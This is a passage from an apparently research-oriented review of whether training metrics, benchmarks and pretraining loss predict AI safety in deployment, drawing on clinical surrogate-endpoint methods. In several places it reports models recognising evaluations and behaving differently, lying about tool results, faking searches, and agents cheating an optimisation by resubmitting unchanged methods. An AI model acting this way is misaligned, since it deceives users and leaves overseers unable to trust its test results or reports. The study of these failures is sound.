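Ge and colleagues examined a surrogate that the FDA now accepts for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The surrogate is minimal residual disease, meaning whether tests can still detect cancer cells after treatment, and the outcome is survival without progression. Across 11 trials, the trial-level R² was 0.68 (95 percent interval 0.28 to 0.89). That is a correlation of about 0.82 (0.53 to 0.94), which falls in IQWiG's middle range. The interval is wide partly because most of the trials had similar effects, and it is hard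 to fit a line through points that lie close together. Developers who test a training metric on very similar interventions will have the same difficulty.

They also simulated the criteria that a research team had used when it presented this surrogate to FDA advisers in 2024. When the true trial-level R² was 0.95 and the association across patients was also substantial, the surrogate met the standard for full validation in only 69 to 75 percent of simulations. When the true R² was 0.65, it still met that standard in about a quarter. The standard for a reasonably likely surrogate excluded almost nothing. A surrogate with a true trial-level R² of 0.30 and no association across patients passed in 98.8 percent of simulations, largely because the method greatly overestimated the association across patients, and a high estimate of that association was enough to qualify.

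A trial-level R² also applies only to a particular population of trials. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, make this explicit for COVID-19 vaccines. Antibody levels might be a good surrogate across the vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021, but that would not justify using them for a vaccine with a different mechanism or against a new variant. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, relax this restriction somewhat by letting the relationship between surrogate and outcome differ in each new study. They estimate how much that relationship varied across past studies, simulate the new study many times, and count how often the treatment is harmful. This directly estimates the risk of the surrogate paradox, but only if the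 new study differs from the old ones about as much as they differed from each other.

### Applying the tests to language models

Schultzberg applies the trial-level approach to changes in language-model products. Companies measure the real effects of these changes in live tests with users. Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an evaluation valid. The examples in the last column apply these claims to safety.

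| Level | What must agree | Example for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A judge's scores and human labels, on single outputs | A harm classifier agrees with human raters |
| Cross-system | Two rankings of different models | Models with better benchmark scores do less harm |
| Unit | Surrogate and outcome within one experiment, with full mediation | Answers with equal reward scores are equally harmful, whichever version wrote them |
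| Trial | Effects of interventions on the surrogate and on the outcome | Changes to training that raise the score reduce harm |

A decision to release a change depends on the trial-level condition. In a product, the unit-level condition is usually hard to check because the evaluation scores outputs, while the outcome is user behavior. Safety researchers can check it more easily when they can score each answer for both reward and harm.

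Unit-level evidence still cannot replace trial-level evidence, and Schultzberg proves this with two constructions. In one, each intervention raises the surrogate by an amount δ, which is 1 or 2 with equal chance. Within each experiment, the outcome depends on the surrogate alone:

S = δZ + noise, T = bS + noise.

Full mediation therefore holds in every experiment. Now let the slope b vary between interventions so that b = c/δ, where c is +1 or −1 with equal probability and does not depend on δ. The effect on the outcome is bδ = c, so an intervention is equally likely to help or harm whether it raises the surrogate by 1 or by 2.

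In the other construction, the surrogate is S = δZ + noise and the outcome is T = δZ + separate noise. The effect on the surrogate equals the effect on the outcome in every experiment, so the surrogate predicts perfectly at the trial level. But within each version, answers with higher scores are no better than answers with lower scores, and the surrogate does not fully mediate the effect on the outcome.

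These are existence proofs, so they do not show how often real metrics behave this way. The first requires a metric whose relationship to the outcome reverses between interventions. That could happen if, for example, longer answers were more careful after one change to the training data but gave more dangerous detail after another.

### Measurement noise and the decision rule

A company's records contain only estimates of the effects of past changes, and the errors in those estimates make a good metric look poor. Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented example of a customer-support agent. The surrogate is the share of sampled replies that a judge considers correct, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within a week. The company has records of 200 past changes, and the true trial-level R² is 0.6.

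True effects on the surrogate have a variance of 4 and measurement adds a variance of 1, so 4/5, or 0.8, of the observed variation is real. For the outcome, the true variance and the noise are both 0.09, so the real share is 0.5. The R² that the company would calculate from its records tends toward

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The company can correct for this by subtracting the known noise variances before calculating R². In simulations with 200 interventions, a true R² of 0.5, and noise as large as the signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53.

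The correction assumes that errors in the surrogate and the outcome are uncorrelated. For the support agent, where the true value is 0.6, the corrected estimate rises to 0.86 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.98 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Errors can be correlated when a team measures both effects on the same conversations. A safety team that grades one batch of answers for both reward and harm runs the same risk, and can reduce it by using a separate batch for each.

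Selective records can also make a metric look better than it is. If a company ran live tests only on changes that already scored well, the correction can subtract more noise than the remaining variation contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated R² is then 1 instead of 0.6. Developers who run full safety evaluations only on checkpoints with promising metrics would create the same kind of selective records.

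Once the company has estimated the relationship, it can use a rule with three outcomes: ship the change on the evaluation alone, kill it, or send it to a live test that randomly assigns users to the old or new version. For a change that raises the measured surrogate by x percentage points, Schultzberg's model predicts an effect on the outcome of about

0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5) points,

with a standard deviation of 0.216. At x = 2.94 the prediction is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, and a normal distribution leaves a 10 percent chance that the true effect is zero or negative. If the company accepts a 10 percent risk, it can ship changes that score above 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, it can kill those below −3.02. This rule ships 14 percent of changes, kills 6 percent and sends the remaining 80 percent to a live test.

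The upper limit is a surrogate threshold effect, and it depends on the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome and on the precision of the evaluation. Halving the evaluation's standard error lowers it to 2.36 points, while an R² of 0.3 raises it to 4.84. A 10 percent risk might be tolerable when the harm is a slightly less helpful support agent, but a developer would probably want a stricter limit for a change that could make a model dangerous. At a 5 percent risk, the threshold is 3.79 points, and only 7 percent of changes clear it.

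These figures apply only if the company knows the true relationship. In simulations where it estimated the relationship from 100 past interventions and aimed to keep the share of harmful changes among those shipped at 5 percent, the actual share was higher in 20 percent of cases. With 400 interventions, that happened in 6 percent of cases. Even 100 interventions is far more than a developer can afford at the scale of the largest training runs.

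### Pooling unlike interventions

The obvious way to get more data is to combine different kinds of intervention, but this can create an association where none exists. Schultzberg's example has two equally common classes of change. Within each class, effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are unrelated, and both have a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. Pooling the classes adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so the pooled R² is

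9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

The surrogate distinguishes the classes but doesn't help a developer choose among changes within one class. Comparing models of very different ability creates the same problem. If more capable models both score higher on a benchmark and behave better, the benchmark can appear to predict safety across models without helping a developer choose between two ways of fine-tuning the same model.

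A less extreme simulation combined two classes of changes, one meant to resemble small prompt changes and the other model replacements. R² was 0.72 for the prompt changes, 0.02 for the model replacements, and 0.27 for the two pooled. When Schultzberg applied the pooled rule to the simulated model replacements with a 5 percent risk limit, 10.6 percent of the shipped changes were harmful. A rule fitted to that class alone would have sent every change to a live test.

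Schultzberg recommends defining the classes before looking at the results, then checking whether they have the same slope and whether the fitted line predicts interventions left out of the analysis. Daniels and Hughes had made a similar check by fitting separate lines to comparisons with a placebo and comparisons with another drug. The slope was about twice as steep for the placebo comparisons, but the uncertainty was large and the evidence favored a single line. Other statisticians let the relationship differ partially between classes of treatment, as in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019). None of these methods helps much with a difference that nobody thinks to look for. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, one intervention in five belonged to a hidden class with a weaker relationship. The pooled R² estimate was nearly right, but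 26 percent of shipped changes were harmful, when the limit was supposed to be 10 percent.

The real data in Schultzberg's paper come from Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded which one drew more clicks. After exclusions, the analysis covers 183 headline changes. The surrogate was a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023, and the shipping threshold was 134 points. Because the score could change by at most 100 points, the rule sent every headline to a live test.

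Poor measurement does not explain this result, since 93 percent of the observed variation in effects on the score and 74 percent of the variation in effects on clicks was real. The more likely reason is that clarity and clicks are different things, as Schultzberg points out. The case is useful mainly as a check that the rule does not lead to action when a metric is precise but irrelevant. The relationship could be stronger for some type of headline than the pooled figure suggests, but 9 to 27 changes of each type are too few to tell.

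### Drift and random audits

When a company ships changes based on the surrogate alone, it stops measuring their outcomes. New outcome data then come only from changes with middling scores, which still go to a live test, so the company may not notice if high scores stop leading to good outcomes.

Schultzberg simulates this for the support agent. From the seventh round of decisions onward, improvements of more than 2 points in the true score make the outcome worse, as they might if the changes had started to exploit the judge. The company ships about 19 of 150 candidates per round, and 31 percent of those are harmful, compared with the promised maximum of 10 percent. A statistical monitor on the remaining live tests detects the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations.

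The remedy is to run live tests on a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship without testing. Random selection makes the sample representative of the shipped changes, so the company can again compare their outcomes with the predictions. In the simulation, auditing 40 percent of these changes detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically within about four rounds. A lower audit rate would also detect it, but more slowly. The audits need not delay releases, because the company can run them while it ships the changes. For safety, a comparable audit would be a full safety evaluation of a random sample of the models that a training metric had cleared. A developer could run it before release, since the purpose is to prevent harm in deployment.

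### Accelerated approval

Medicine has long acted on surrogates and checked the outcome afterward. Since 1992, the FDA has allowed accelerated approval of drugs based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails to show the expected benefit. In principle, this requirement is stricter than a random audit because it covers every drug approved this way.

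Defenders of the program argue that it gets effective drugs to patients sooner. Hsiao and Parast cite Gleevec (imatinib), a drug for chronic myelogenous leukemia, a blood cancer. The FDA first approved it because it improved blood counts and other laboratory measures, and later studies showed that patients also lived longer.

Critics point to approvals where the surrogate was weak or the clinical benefit was never confirmed. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, after a small trial showed a slight increase in the protein dystrophin. The agency's scientific staff and advisory committee had opposed the approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, although no completed study had confirmed a clinical benefit. In 2021 the agency again went against the advice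 of its staff and advisers when it approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug reduced beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its statistical reviewers had found no association between changes in amyloid and changes in symptoms in the company's main trials. Because those trials had measured both the surrogate and the outcome, this was a stronger warning than a lack of evidence would have been.

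In a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA had conducted for cancer drugs, only one found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. For most of the other drugs, the surrogate gave little reason for confidence before the survival data came in. Those drugs may still have been useful, because a drug can prolong life even if its surrogate is a poor guide to how much.

Part of the problem is that a company already selling a drug has little incentive to hurry a trial that could take it off the market. The FDA tends to reach a final decision sooner when the confirmatory trial has begun before approval. The Federation of American Scientists would keep accelerated approval but have public agencies fund validation studies and the FDA re-examine its accepted surrogates every year. The federation argues that reliable surrogates would make drug development more efficient,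 especially for small companies, though companies might object that these changes would slow it. An AI developer that has released a model because its training metrics looked good has a similar incentive to put off the audit, so it would help to commit to an audit and an auditor before the release.

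## What counts as the safety outcome

To test whether a training metric predicts safety, researchers need a measure of safety. Most studies use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the model's answers, and treat the score as the safety outcome. But the score is itself a surrogate for how the model behaves with real users. Safety benchmarks assume that behavior under test conditions reliably stands in for behavior in deployment, which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls a "silent assumption".

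The full chain has four stages:

1. The training metric, such as the average reward-model score.
2. A safety test, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses on a benchmark.
3. Behavior in deployment, such as how often the model gives real users harmful answers.
4. Harm, such as the injuries or financial losses that follow.

Fairly strong evidence for two neighboring links can still leave the ends of the chain unconnected. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the metric and the test across a set of models, and r₂₃ is the correlation between the test and behavior in deployment, then the correlation between the metric and behavior in deployment can lie anywhere in the range

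r₁₂ r₂₃ ± √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

If two of the correlations among three variables are 0.7, the third can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1 (0.49 ± 0.51). Even if both are 0.9, the third can be as low as 0.62.

### What safety benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81 percent) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Only two look for unanticipated risks. In 143 benchmarks (68 percent), the model answers just a single message. Most (79 percent) mainly report a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. The counts also weight all benchmarks equally, regardless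 of how widely developers use them.

Researchers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of scenarios, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy." Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

One reason is that benchmarks rarely reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by that kind's share of real traffic. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to two kinds of harmful request, one that makes up 1 in 10,000 real messages and another that makes up 1 in 100. A change to training raises refusals of the rare kind from 80 to 98 percent and lowers refusals of the common kind from 98 to 96 percent. The benchmark score rises from 89 to 97 percent, but harmful answers increase from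 22 to about 40 per 100,000 messages. The change could still reduce total harm if the rare requests are much more dangerous, but a pass rate doesn't measure how dangerous requests are either.

### Evaluation awareness

Test results can also fail to predict behavior in deployment because the model recognizes the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking closed questions about where each came from. The score was AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

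These scores measure what models can detect when asked, but not whether a model thinks about the question unprompted or acts on the answer. If a model does act on it, a test can overstate or understate its safety. The model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which steering, or altering the internal activations that represent this awareness, changed how often models complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of such effects vary between models. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning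 models in which adding or removing written statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating awareness as a single quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models' reasoning about a test of ability from their reasoning about a test of safety, and links the first to compliance. A model that thinks it is being tested on following formatting instructions has a reason to comply. The overall rate of awareness can therefore change while the part that matters for safety stays the same.

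Test awareness makes training metrics especially hard to judge because training can change it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent by the end. If a training change makes a model better at spotting tests, its safety score may rise while its behavior with real users stays the same. A developer who compares two versions of a model on a safety test should also compare how often each version recognizes the test.

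Some outside evaluators discount their own results for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found low rates of misbehavior in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo said these rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment," given the model's awareness of being evaluated.

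### Replaying real conversations

One way around both unrealistic prompts and evaluation awareness is to test a new model on conversations that real users have already had. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample conversations at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
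2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grading model check each reply for specific kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of behavior, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence, inventing facts and lying about the results of tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, but revised them after release, on April 20, because they had improved the simulation. They first looked at the outcomes a day later.

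Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts," a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Across the three new releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

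This is direct evidence on the link between a safety test and deployment, and it is not encouraging for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses came from extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the test predicted no change. The sample is also small, and only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. Difficult prompts remain useful for finding weaknesses, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

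Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviors are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The correlation between forecast and actual *changes* from GPT-5.2 is only about 0.4, or 0.7 without the worst miss. The 60 pairs also come from only three interventions, because each release changes every category at once.

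Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous release's rates did. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average by the registered score. It did better in the categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8 of 11. It also beat estimates based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not call that result confirmatory because they corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

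The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast of the large rise in lying about tools was almost exact. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a sharp fall, but the behavior tripled, so the predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. When they removed those differences from the comparison, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

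GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so the study measures how well the simulation predicts what that grader will flag. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception, the forecast and the outcome can agree while both are too low. Model judges of safety can be unreliable, and for misaligned behavior the grader also relied on the tested model's written reasoning to reveal its intent.

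The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI.

The simulation largely solved the problem of models recognizing tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with between 98.9 and 100 percent of traditional tests. Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original session and a copy of the code. A model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance. OpenAI has since used simulation for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its predecessor across more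 than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT's traffic.

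The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and their correlation with real rates was 0.65. They are useful for telling common failures from rare ones, but much less useful for judging a training change that might alter a rate by half. Errors were also about 37 times larger in six categories involving tool use, which WildChat's short conversations hardly cover. As models use tools more, forecasts based on old chat data will probably become less accurate.

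Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four developers by how often a judge found any misaligned behavior in their WildChat replies. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings almost matched (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri has one AI model put another through simulated scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehavior, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary requests. Both measures may detect a general tendency toward misalignment, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as hallucination. In either case, the agreement doesn't show that either measure predicts behavior in deployment, because both could miss the same problems.

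### From behavior to harm

The last link depends on what people do with a model's answers. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalyzes a randomized trial of language models as medical assistants for the public. The models identified the condition in 95 percent of cases when given complete descriptions written by doctors. People who consulted the models identified it in 34 percent of cases, no better than people without a model.

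Raman and colleagues split the 61-point gap into parts. Accuracy fell from 95 to 83 percent when patients wrote the descriptions, then to 64 percent when the information also came out over several messages. A better benchmark could include both conditions. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 points to how people used the answers, which no benchmark of the model alone can measure. The split comes from one trial, and the sizes of the parts depend on the order of the changes.

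A similar gap could exist for safety, in either direction. A user may ignore a dangerous answer, or combine several harmless-looking ones into something dangerous.

### Optimizing the safety tests themselves

If a developer trains a model directly against a set of safety tests, its scores may rise without any wider improvement in safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide a large test of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not succeed by improving only one.

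The gains carried over to measures the agents had not optimized. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved a benchmark the agents never saw. Models trained with the methods chosen for further testing did better than the untrained models in almost all of the Petri audits, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Several different tests of the same failure are therefore a much safer training target than one.

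The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 runs, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

These results are good evidence that some safety measures remain useful after being optimized, at least when checked against other safety tests. They don't show what would happen with real users. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations proxies for misalignment in deployment, and they did not check whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a further experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent optimized the Petri score directly. The resulting score nearly matched the released model's, but Petri could no longer serve as an independent check because it was the training target.

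### Naming the endpoint

Anyone claiming that a metric predicts safety should state which outcome the study measured and where it falls in the chain from training metric to benchmark to deployment. Comparing a reward score with a benchmark tests only the first link. Extending the result to deployment requires separate evidence that the benchmark predicts safety there, preferably from similar changes to training.

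| Study | What stood in for the endpoint | Endpoint measured | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Scores on the optimized benchmarks | Scores on an unseen benchmark and in Petri audits | Safety test |
| Sheahan and Carroll | Replies to old public conversations | Flagged replies in real traffic | Behavior in deployment |
| Williams and colleagues | Replies to recent private conversations | Flagged replies in real traffic | Behavior in deployment |
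| Raman and colleagues | The model's own diagnoses | Diagnoses by people using the model | Between behavior and harm |

Most research on training metrics measures safety only with tests. Evidence from real users is much scarcer but exists for a few cases, such as the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

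## Pretraining loss

Developers can measure a model's pretraining loss well before they train it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so it would be very useful if loss predicted safety. Most research on loss is about how capable the finished model will be, and more capable models are safer in some respects and more dangerous in others.

### How loss is calculated

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose a text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris." If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens:

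L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens).

If the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, the losses are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.11, and the average loss is 0.60. Many researchers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss (1.83 here), or log-perplexity, which is the average loss itself.

Developers usually calculate loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. Two models' losses can be compared only if they are calculated on the same text, and they must be corrected first if the models split text into tokens differently.

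The formula has no term for truth or harm. If a web page repeats the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, a model gets a lower loss on that page by giving the myth a higher probability.

### OpenAI's loss record

Developers rarely publish the losses of their leading models, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare losses with each other and use them to inform shared safety standards. The published losses cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

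Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Some of the acceleration could come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord considers it possible, and that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out sample is small. Another objection is that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated. This weakens the objection,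 although the OpenAI models could differ.

### What loss predicts about capability

Loss is a good guide to general ability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across models of different sizes and architectures, provided they were all trained on the same data. This condition is a problem for safety work, where changing the data is one of the most common interventions.

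Base-model loss also does not reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov estimated this gap for 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Base-model loss and release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. Release date is a proxy for every other improvement developers made over those 18 months, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

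The recent acceleration in loss does not clearly show up in general capability either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no similar break in trend. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

The relationship is much less regular on single tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of training experiments. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

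The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by testing them on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The RedPajama models appeared better when matched by loss on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared better when matched by loss on programming code.

They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found three whose trends differed between them. In one case, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models in one study had such similar losses, much as the effects in the myeloma trials were too similar to fit a line well.

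These results come from existing experiments that may share unknown biases, and better methods might make more tasks predictable. But a safety benchmark is a single task, so a developer should not assume that its scores follow loss just because average ability does.

### Safety benchmarks and capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models, which captured 71 percent of the total variation. They treated this combination as a capability score and calculated its rank correlation with scores on each safety benchmark.

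Scores on two popular alignment benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. The correlations with training compute were nearly the same, at 0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena.

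Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A developer could improve its MT-Bench score simply by training a larger model, which would also have a lower loss. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably guess in advance which safety benchmark scores will rise with capability. In machine ethics, for example, models' knowledge of ordinary moral judgments rose with capability, but their resistance to sycophancy did not. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

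The study is weaker evidence about loss than about capability, because Ren and colleagues did not use loss as a predictor. Even if loss and capability correlated at 0.9 across the same models (ignoring the sign), loss and MT-Bench could correlate at only 0.44. The models also ranged from a half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B, so the pattern may not hold between two versions of the same model.

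### Truthfulness, hazardous knowledge and toxicity

The relationship between capability and truthfulness has reversed over time. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it in 2021, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested later, more capable ones did better. A likely explanation is that a base model that predicts human writing well also reproduces popular errors, while later training teaches a chat model to answer with the facts it has learned. If so, lower loss gives a model more knowledge, but later training largely determines whether users get true answers.

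Hazardous knowledge tends to increase as pretraining loss falls. Predicting technical text well requires knowing its subject, and some of that text is about pathogens or computer intrusion. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models correctly answered more questions on a benchmark of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

A developer can try to prevent this by removing dangerous text from the training data, but average loss would barely change. Suppose such text makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens of the held-out set, and removing it from training raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 3. The average loss then rises by only 0.0002, much less than even the slow yearly improvement in OpenAI's record before 2026. To see the difference, the developer would need to calculate loss on the dangerous text separately or test the model's knowledge directly.

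Toxicity raises a similar problem. A model lowers its loss by predicting the insults in a hateful forum post as well as the courtesies in a polite reply, so better prediction makes a base model better at continuing both kinds of text. Average loss combines the two in a single number. How often users see toxic answers depends on their prompts, the mix of training text and later training.

### Whether lower loss makes later alignment easier

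In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case in which longer pretraining made a model respond worse to the training that makes it helpful and safe, although a stronger base model might be expected to respond better. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same data.

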